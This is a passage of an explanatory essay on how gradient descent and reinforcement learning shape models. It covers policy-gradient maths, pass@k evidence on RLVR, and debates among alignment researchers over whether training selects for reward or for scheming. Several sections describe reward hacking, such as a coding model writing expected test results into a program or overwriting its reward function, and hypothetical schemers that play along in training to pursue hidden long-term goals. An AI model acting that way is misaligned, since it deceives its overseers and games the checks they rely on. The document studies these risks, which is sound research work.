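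In these networks, changing the scale of a layer's weights doesn't change any classification, so the volumes of good and bad solutions were the same throughout. Only the path of SGD changed, and its accuracy rose by almost 13 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also found that making the networks wider helped SGD but did little for random sampling, while making them deeper hurt both. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture. Their result for width partly agrees with that of Alexander and colleagues, in whose models extra width harmed random sampling.

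These experiments used very little data, however. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that studies with few examples tended to find an advantage for SGD, whereas Yang and colleagues (2026), using larger datasets, found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as trained ones or better. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied intermediate dataset sizes of 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes.

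Guess & Check would take far too long at these sizes. Pakman and colleagues instead gave every weight only two possible values and used a method from physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The computer flips a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how common each combination is. It is less likely to accept moves towards common combinations, so it also visits rare ones, and the estimates improve until it visits all of them about equally often. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours. The results for the smallest of their three networks were as follows:

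| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent, full data | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 30 items of clothing | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 300 items of clothing | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| 600 items of clothing | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the path matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data grow. The gap between random sampling and gradient training shrank in all 12 of their comparisons as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew in four. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 percentage points in every comparison.

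Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on how one measures it. With 30 digits, the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under gradient descent on the full data. With 600 digits it made 2.2 times as many, although the gap in percentage points had more than halved. For SGD on the same task, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images and found slightly lower error for random sampling, which fits the idea that the gap eventually closes. But they used a different kind of network and an approximation, so their result isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

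Pakman and colleagues also question how much volume explains. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the data used to test it, so saying that good solutions have a large volume may do little more than restate the result. They think the more basic fact is that random parameters tend to produce simple functions. Good solutions then take up more volume when the true pattern in the data is also simple.

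A theorem from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, makes this idea precise for networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly at random from those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then with high probability the fraction of new inputs on which the random network is wrong is at most about

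$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The proof builds many big networks around one small network that works. Parts of the big network that hardly affect the output can vary freely, so a simple solution appears in far more versions than a complicated one that needs most of the weights. Madhow and Wang also have to show that the small network still works when its weights shift slightly, since a single exact setting of continuous weights has no volume.

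For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10, and a small network of width 10 and depth 3, the product is 300,000. The large network has about 10 million weights, so the bound can become useful with much less data than counting its weights would suggest. It still gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of 600 images. The bound also gets weaker as W grows, which is consistent with the harm from extra width that Alexander and colleagues found.

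Madhow and Wang call uniform sampling the "dumbest possible" learning rule and say it is infeasible. Their theorem shows that a network can generalise without gradient descent if the data have a simple enough explanation. It doesn't show that gradient descent reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, and in Peleg and Hein's experiment it clearly didn't.

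## High reward: which behaviour reinforcement learning can reinforce

Supervised training uses a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own examples by acting, and the reward function scores only the actions it takes. A behaviour that would earn a very high reward therefore has no effect on training if the policy never tries it.

### How reward enters the update

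Suppose a policy chooses a single action. It takes action a with probability π(a), and that action earns a reward of R(a). The expected reward is each reward multiplied by its probability, all added up:

$$J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)$$

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

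The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the policy-gradient update can estimate it from one sampled action at a time, without the rewards of the other actions. Subtracting the average reward from every R(a) usually makes this estimate less noisy. It leaves the gradient itself unchanged because the probabilities always add up to one, so their slopes add up to zero.

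In this formula, π(a) multiplies R(a), so a reward counts only in proportion to how often the policy takes the action. "Training selects for high reward" leaves this out. Suppose one action earns 1 and a better one earns 100, but the policy takes the better action only once in a million tries. Its probability, p, comes from a score, s, through the logistic function, whose slope is p(1 − p). The expected reward is 1 + 99p, and the expected push on the score is

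$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = 99\,p\,(1-p) \approx 0.0001$$

If the policy took both actions equally often, the same rewards would give a push of about 25.

Even the figure of 0.0001 is an average over very unequal cases. In a run of 1,000 episodes, the policy has only a 0.1% chance of ever taking the better action. In the other 99.9% of runs, every reward is 1, equal to the average, so the update is exactly zero. Raising the better action's reward to a million would raise the expected push to about 1, but 99.9% of runs would still leave the policy unchanged.

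In this example, the expected reward always rises as s increases, so there is no valley for the run to get stuck in. But the slope is extremely flat at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no sampling noise, the better action would take about 100,000 steps to become common.

In supervised training on the same choice, if the data give the better action as the right answer and the loss is −log p, the push on the score is 1 − p. That is almost exactly 1, about 10,000 times as large as in reinforcement learning, and it comes at every step.

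Engineers can make the policy try actions it would otherwise seldom take, which researchers call exploration. If the policy chose between the two actions at random in 1% of episodes, it would take the better one in about five episodes out of 1,000. Random choice works less well for long outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a good one.

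### Turner and Christiano on lower loss

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He thought researchers too often treated reward as a goal the agent receives, or as a measure of how good each outcome is. Reward sets the size and direction of the change that training makes to the network after it has acted. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see which arguments still hold. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up.

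We can't tell from the update formula alone whether such a robot would come to care about the button, because that is a question about its motives. The formula does support Turner's point that reward changes the network through what the network did.

He used this point against theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the best policy. One classic method, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. If a distant state has a huge reward (Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world), repeated updates spread its value to the neighbouring states, then to their neighbours, until the policy leads there from anywhere. An agent acting in the real world has no such table, and it would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

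Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but he didn't see why this should change what people expect from training. He wrote that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to produce A, even though the shape of the loss surface may complicate matters. He also asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, had learned to use the meanings of words. If gradient descent strengthens only what a network already does, it isn't clear how GPT-3 could have started doing this.

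Turner replied that a lower loss may be a good reason to expect A, but that it doesn't explain causally how training would get there. He also thought GPT-3 was a poor comparison, because supervised learning supplies exact gradients towards the desired output, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning doesn't update on experiences it hasn't had. He gave the example of an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never reaches the blueberry, the reward of 100 doesn't affect any update.

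The two-action case suggests when each of them is right. In the supervised version, the better action gets a push of about 1 at every step, so its lower loss explains most of what happens. In the reinforcement learning version, the better action's higher reward has usually had no effect after 1,000 episodes. But if the policy already took that action 1% of the time, the expected push would be 0.98 and 1,000 episodes would include about ten tries, so Christiano's reason would be a good one. To apply it, we need to know how often the current policy produces the behaviour, as well as how much reward the behaviour would get.

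Christiano doubted that exploration was the real obstacle. He argued that unless the reward is nearly perfect, ordinary training will include cases where earning reward differs from completing the task, so the agent will meet them without looking for them. His argument is plausible for common flaws. For example, a coding model that sometimes passes the tests without solving the problem will earn reward for it straight away. The argument is less plausible for behaviour the policy almost never produces, such as altering the program that computes the reward.

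### Is "selection" the clearer image?

Turner prefers to say that reward "chisels" the network. Readers of another essay, which argued that models don't "get" reward, disagreed about whether "selection" would be a better word. One summarised the essay as saying that reinforcement learning selects for behaviour that the reward function scored highly, and found this more intuitive than the chisel. This description also allows for a selected model that isn't trying to get reward at all.

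Another reader warned that "selection", taken naively, suggests drawing evenly from all the random networks that would get a low loss, which is close to what Guess & Check does. The essay had called it obvious that reinforcement learning would exert selection pressure towards a model whose internal goal closely matches the reward. This reader answered that it depends on which models are nearby, because there may be no path to a high-reward model whose neighbours all have low reward.

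Others pointed out that evolution has the same limitation, yet everybody calls it selection. The reader accepted the comparison as long as people remember the small variations as well as the selection. They also discussed whether training steadily closes off options, just as fish could evolve into humans or orcas but orcas supposedly can't evolve into humans. One participant disagreed, because the same trait often evolves more than once, even within a lineage.

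Policy-gradient training can also steer a policy away from a good action, because lowering an action's probability reduces the chance of discovering that this was a mistake. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The second action is worth ten times as much on average, but there is a 73% chance that its first three tries all give nothing. Each of these failures makes the policy less likely to try it again.

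So "selection" fits the actions in a batch, but not policies that the run never approaches.

### Gwern's objection and reward hacking

The writer Gwern objected that Turner's claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which excludes humans and language models. Gwern also argued that the claim can fail even within that class, because a policy-gradient method can train a network that itself learns from reward.

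The example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network with no input learns to pull it. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, and further training takes a long time to change this. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can receive its past rewards as input. After the reward moves, it might pull the wrong lever about five times and then switch, with no change to its weights.

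The example supports Gwern's point, but it doesn't change how the network learned to switch levers. Switching must have brought more reward in episodes the network played, so the rewarded lever must have changed during training. If it had always been the left one, always pulling left would have brought just as much reward. The usual methods for training language models on checkable tasks, including PPO and GRPO, are policy-gradient methods, so the update formula is still in common use.

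Gwern cited reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend, as evidence that language models do optimise for reward. In a later essay, Turner replied that the term covers two behaviours. A model might try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Or it might find an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. He thought nearly all the observed cases were of the second kind, which he calls specification gaming, and that his 2022 argument had never been about it.

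Turner did withdraw one of his original arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would have no knowledge of reward early in training, and so no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. His concession is about exploration, because pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, can make a behaviour common enough for reward to reinforce it.

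### New abilities or better odds?

If reward acts only on what a policy already does, reinforcement learning might make a language model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p at each attempt, this is

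$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. The tasks covered mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

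A model can get better on average while losing problems. Here is a made-up case with two problems:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during a training run. The average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Increasing the number of answers per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better in the end. On one competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

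They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. We would expect this from the two-action case, since the teacher's solutions push the student towards answers it would rarely have written itself.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* helps show where the improvement occurs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They also built a hybrid that sampled from the base model but used the trained model's choice wherever the base and trained models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of the tokens.

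| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model was gone by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the hybrid kept most of the trained model's first-attempt gain, and at 256 attempts it solved more problems than the trained model. Its lead over the base model at 256 could be due to chance. The comparison gives every system the same number of attempts, although the hybrid runs both models for each token.

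Reinforcement learning might have produced the original gain only by sharpening the base model, making likely answers even likelier. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sampling method that sharpens the base model's probabilities without any training. The method scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. Sharpening favours answers that were already probable, whether or not they are right, while reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

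Copying the trained model's habits by rule didn't work either. Forcing the base model to start its answers with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" about six times per answer, usually before checking something. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The gain seems to depend on making particular choices in the right context.

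*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, so correct answers were not rare before reinforcement learning. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to better formatting, and reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

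### Objections to the pass@k evidence

A base model might reach the right answer by luck after hundreds of attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also right. They had a language model judge each answer's reasoning several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on easier problems, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

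A reward for right answers can also improve reasoning that nobody scores. Suppose a model uses sound reasoning in 10% of its answers and flawed reasoning in the rest. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. Sound reasoning averages 0.63 above this and flawed reasoning 0.07 below it, so the update tends to make sound reasoning more likely.

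It does this inefficiently at first. In the same example, two-thirds of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each gets as much reinforcement as a right answer with sound reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run, many right answers to the easier training questions still contained flawed reasoning after the success rate had approached 100%. Their argument also holds only if some of the reasoning is sound at the start. If the share were zero instead of 10%, the update would have no sound reasoning to favour.

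Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading every successful attempt at the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model had found at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same overall pattern in coding, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. So guessing may inflate the base models' scores on some competition problems, but probably doesn't explain the whole result.

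Another objection is that standard training wastes updates if the goal is to raise pass@256. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a 1 in 8 chance of solving a problem is already practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. So when training uses eight attempts per problem, a problem solved even once can add almost nothing more to pass@256, but training on it can still concentrate probability on a few favoured solutions. In the paper's run, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

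On this account, pass@256 can fall even when training has taught the model to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues found that, early in training, the model began solving some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes may be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

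Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Failures alone can produce this improvement if a wrong answer earns −1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. Each failure then makes that answer less likely and shifts probability to other answers, some of which may be right. The selected problems also include some that the model can sometimes solve. With a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

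The starting model may matter as well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that the usual narrowing occurs because models have already trained on written solutions to the same questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments. Also, 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

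### Selecting strategies and combining steps

Nobody knows exactly what a production model had learned before reinforcement learning began. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a small model learned beforehand by teaching it an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In each problem, the model must find either the result of several operations on a starting number or the starting number that led to a given result. One strategy is to work forwards from the start, and another is to work backwards from the result.

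They taught some models only one strategy and others a random mixture of both, using problems with two to five operations. All the models got about 80% of these problems right. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, with essentially no improvement on the type of problem that didn't suit their strategy. The mixed models reached at least 95% on both types, mainly by learning which strategy to use on which problem.

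"Selection" fits this case most clearly, because the models already produced both strategies and reward made the better one more common for each type of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear. A smaller part of the gain came from the models getting better at carrying out the strategies they already had.

Getting better at single steps can nevertheless help a model produce whole solutions that it would almost never have produced before. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions gives it almost nothing to learn from. But on a one-step problem, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If training on one-step problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, and this improvement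 carries over to the six-step problem, the model will solve that problem 53% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that a model gets no reward signal from a solution it can't sample, but argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the base model could already do the individual steps. Pass@256 would rise from about 0.03% to nearly 100%.

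There is some evidence that such combinations occur. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that split evenly into two parts before they learned long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided structures remained difficult.

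*Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary mathematics problems so that solving each one requires the answer to the one before. After reinforcement learning on pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Training on combinations therefore helped, but this comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show what the base model could have done with many attempts.

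*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining often covers the tasks in standard mathematics benchmarks heavily, while artificial tasks can meet both conditions.

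The policy-gradient update helps explain why difficulty matters. GRPO subtracts the average reward of eight answers to a problem from each answer's reward, so a group provides a signal only if some answers are right and others are wrong. This happens for 99% of groups when the success rate is 50%, about 8% when it is 1% or 99%, and about eight in a million when it is one in a million.

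## Inferring what a model is like inside from what training selects for

It is much easier to measure a model's reward or loss than to find out how the model works inside. People who worry about future AI systems therefore often reason from one to the other. Training selects for low loss, they say, and a model that reasons in a certain way would have a lower loss, so training will produce a model that reasons in that way. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

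1. Training lowers the loss.
2. A model of kind A would have a lower loss than a model of kind B.
3. Training can get from the current model to one of kind A.
4. The difference in loss is large enough to outweigh the other biases of training before the run stops.

The conclusion doesn't follow if any of these is missing. In the two-valley example, a run from x = 0.5 lowers the loss, but small steps can't reach the left-hand valley, where the loss is far lower. In the example of the rare action with a reward of 100, there is a route, but it takes about 100,000 steps, so a run of 1,000 would end too soon.

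"Training selects for low loss" literally means only that training lowers the loss. People can easily read more into it, because the last two premises hold automatically in candidate selection. A computer that scores 41 points and keeps the best can reach every point on the list, and it will keep the best one even if the lead is only one millionth. Someone who pictures training this way needs to show only that A would have a lower loss. For gradient descent, they also need evidence that training has a route to A and that the difference in loss is large enough to matter.

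### Turner and Hubinger on "selects for"

Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger argued about this in 2023, in the comments on Carlsmith's report on scheming. Hubinger had suggested that scheming might be the easiest way for a model to work out how to do well in training. A model could memorise a detailed specification of what earns a good score, but a model with almost any long-term goal could work out from its general knowledge that scoring well would serve that goal, so it might not need to memorise as much.

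Turner thought this assumed a "need to do well in training" that nobody had established. He said people often decide informally how well an algorithm would score, think up an English description of one that would score better, and conclude that SGD has an incentive to pick the better one. He didn't think loss constrained training so tightly.

His evidence was that engineers often stop runs early to save computation, and that distillation can beat direct training. In distillation, a network learns to imitate a larger network's output probabilities. It can reach a substantially lower loss than a network of the same size trained directly on the data until it stops improving, so direct training missed a better setting of the weights. This is good evidence that training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, but weaker evidence against Christiano's more modest view that a model's lower loss is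 an initial reason to expect training to produce it.

Hubinger replied that SGD selects models on some combination of loss and inductive biases, meaning whatever favours one solution over another apart from fit to the data. Since nobody knows the exact trade-off, he proposed holding one of the two fixed and asking what would do best on the other. A simple way to write such a trade-off is

$$\text{score} = L + \lambda C$$

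Here L is the loss, C is a measure of whatever the biases work against, such as complexity, and λ is the weight they carry. The model with the lowest score wins. Three invented models show how much depends on λ:

| Model | Loss | Complexity | Score, λ = 0.001 | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.10 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
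| R | 0.05 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.15 | 2.05 |

R wins in the first case, Q in the second and P in the third. Hubinger's method does not need λ. Q is the simplest model with a loss of 0.10 or less, and it also has the lowest loss of any model with a complexity of 3 or less. But if we require a loss of 0.05 or less, the simplest model is R. He suggested requiring the performance we expect from powerful future models.

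This is an improvement on asking which model has the lowest loss. If these are the only possible models, engineers who end up with a loss of 0.05 must have R, however they got it. If many models have that loss, though, the method also requires SGD to favour the simplest of them. Turner later denied that anyone knows that SGD selects on a combination of loss and simplicity.

The two-valley example supports his doubt. A score that depends only on the finished model ranks the two valleys the same way for every run, but the valley a run ends in depends on where it starts, so no such score can predict every run. Hubinger's method is more reliable where the starting point and route make little difference to the result. Experiments comparing SGD with random sampling suggest that how much they matter varies with the task and the settings.

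Turner also accused his opponents of a motte-and-bailey, arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticised. The bold claim was that we select models to minimise loss, so it is a huge problem if deceptive models have a lower loss. The modest one was that thinking about loss and biases together gives some evidence about what SGD produces. Hubinger answered that different people believe different things, and that he wasn't responsible for claims he hadn't made. Turner said he saw signs of both claims in Hubinger's own comments.

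The accusation is only partly fair. Hubinger had said that an aligned model can do well without thinking about training, and he openly treated performance as an assumption. In his view, training selects for algorithms that get a low loss, not for algorithms that aim for one. The distinction is useful because a network can predict text well without containing any representation of its loss.

But Hubinger also said that training "obviously" selects for low-loss algorithms, when the dispute was about how strongly it does so. Turner asked what the empirical content of this claim was, and whether Hubinger could restate it without the words "selects for". One restatement is that trained models have a much lower loss than untrained ones. That is true, but it doesn't help us decide whether to expect Q or R. A stronger one is that if engineers repeated a training run many times, algorithms with lower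 loss would turn up more often. This would help us decide, and researchers could test it on small networks, but it isn't obvious.

Carlsmith pointed out in the discussion that his report treats this as a separate question, which he calls "slack". The more slack there is in training, the less we can infer about the final model from a small advantage in reward.

### Counting possible schemers

One of the arguments in that report compares only models that already earn high reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that would do well:

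- a model that values collecting gold coins in the episode;
- a model that values something that almost always goes with this, such as collecting round gold objects;
- a model that values the reward itself;
- a schemer with some long-term goal.

The first three need fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as playing along would help it get them. So there seem to be more possible schemers than other high-reward models, and the conclusion of the "strict" counting argument is that SGD will probably produce a schemer.

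Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version, because it treats SGD as if it were equally likely to pick any high-reward model. He returns to the restaurant example, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food for dinner. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and if we have no idea which cuisine he prefers, we might say 50% instead. The answer depends on whether we count restaurants or cuisines, and for models it likewise depends on whether we count individual goals or kinds of model.

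Counting can also go wrong by ignoring how much training narrows the options. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people build cars anyway. In another of Carlsmith's examples, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about 10^30 to one, a ratio he stresses he made up. If each gradient step can at least halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio. Large runs take many more steps than that, and the DeepSeek run described earlier took about 447,000.

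The example shows that a huge ratio needn't be decisive, but the halving is made up too. A gradient step changes a single network and doesn't eliminate goals from a list. Suppose we instead describe each step as multiplying the odds of a non-schemer by some factor. If the factor is 2, it takes 100 steps to overcome the ratio. If it is 1.0001, it takes about 693,000, which is more than the DeepSeek run had. If the two kinds of model do equally well on everything that affects training, the factor is 1 and no number of steps is enough. Since the counting argument assumes that all these models earn high reward, a factor close to 1 is a serious possibility.

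One critic of the report argued that counting networks instead of goals gives the opposite result. An image generator could form a picture of a llama in its early layers, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas and only one way of not drawing a llama, so counting llamas suggests that most image generators form one first. But the llama circuits would use weights that could have almost any value in a network that draws the requested picture directly, so more networks draw it directly.

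For example, suppose a network has 100 weights with two possible values each. If a direct solution fixes 60 of them, the other 40 can vary, so there are 2^40 direct networks. If a scheming solution has to fix 80, because it also represents a goal and reasons from it, there are only 2^20 scheming networks for each goal. Even with 1,000 possible goals, the direct networks outnumber the scheming ones by about a thousand to one.

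Hubinger thought this misdescribed the direct solution, which also needs a way of working out how to do well. If memorising the necessary details takes 85 weights instead of 60, there are only 2^15 direct networks, and the scheming ones outnumber them by 32,000 to one. The dispute therefore depends on how many weights each design needs, which neither side had measured. Even a correct count would predict the result only if SGD reached solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, which it did in Mingard and colleagues' experiment but not in Peleg and Hein's.

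### Two ways for simplicity to matter

Carlsmith describes two ways, or "frames", in which a difference between schemers and other models could affect training. In the "contributors to reward" frame, a property such as simplicity matters only if it helps the model earn reward. A schemer with a simpler goal might need fewer parameters to store it, and could use the spare parameters to do its task better. In the "extra criteria" frame, SGD favours simplicity even between models with equal reward. It might even favour a simpler model with a slightly lower reward, as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits the data less well.

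The frames can lead to very different conclusions from the same facts. Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model has about 10^15 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Such a small saving seems unlikely to raise the reward noticeably. It might still matter in the extra-criteria frame, but only if SGD has a strong bias towards simple goals, which needs separate evidence.

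Hubinger told Carlsmith that the frames are two views of the same question, much as in his trade-off between loss and biases. Carlsmith wasn't convinced that this makes the choice between them irrelevant. He imagines a buyer who tries very hard to find the cheapest house but also has some other, poorly understood criteria. He would look at the prices to predict which house this person bought. This is sensible for house buyers because they can compare every house on the market. The analogy assumes that training can also reach the cheapest house. A closer analogy would be a buyer who can only move next door, and only if the house there is cheaper.

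Reward can also count against scheming. Carlsmith points out that schemers have to do extra reasoning, for instance to decide that they should play along, which uses computation that another model could use for the task. He thinks SGD might therefore favour a non-schemer even if that had substantial disadvantages, and calls this a key source of hope. This argument depends on the same two premises as the argument for expecting schemers, because training has to be able to reach the non-schemer and the savings in computation have to be large enough to matter.

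Carlsmith does give weight to a "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. It still depends partly on how many goals could lead a model to scheme. He wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model plays along because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one very particular goal.

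A common objection is that the same reasoning would predict overfitting, because there are very many ways for a model to fit its training data but fail on new data. Yet trained networks usually generalise well. Carlsmith agrees that, by this reasoning, someone who knew nothing about SGD's biases would have to take overfitting seriously. The objection shows that SGD has strong biases that counting leaves out, but not that these biases make scheming less likely, because a schemer that cooperates with training would also do well on new test data.

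*Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* argues against the counting argument, a common reason for thinking that models will scheme. The essay claims only to remove that reason, not to prove that models won't scheme. One reader objected that it counts functions, which isn't how people usually make the argument.

Evidence from actual models is more informative than either count. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero contained no traces of scheming in ordinary training environments, although nobody had trained that model to keep its reasoning harmless. The essay argues that this is partly because pretraining on human text makes a model very unlikely to scheme while trying hard to solve a mathematics problem. If so, there is little scheming for reward to strengthen. But this evidence comes from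 early reasoning models and covers only the reasoning they wrote down.

### Does training favour internal search?

Another version of the argument concerns how a model makes decisions. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper led by Hubinger, argues that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a search can be a very compact one. A network could store a game's rules, a goal and a method for finding good moves, instead of the right move for every position. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we can probably rule out a model made of many separate habits, because an explicit search with a simple goal would be so much more compact.

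*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this by distinguishing two kinds of simplicity. The compactness argument measures simplicity by the length of a program's description, which ignores how long the program takes to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items.

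Human programmers often prefer short programs because they take less time to write. A network, by contrast, may have a trillion parameters to store things in, but it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each output. The essay gives the example of 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, or five billion in total. If judging one possible move took a tenth of this, the network could compare at most ten moves, with no computation left to come up with them. Using all five billion operations to make one good guess directly might well give a lower loss.

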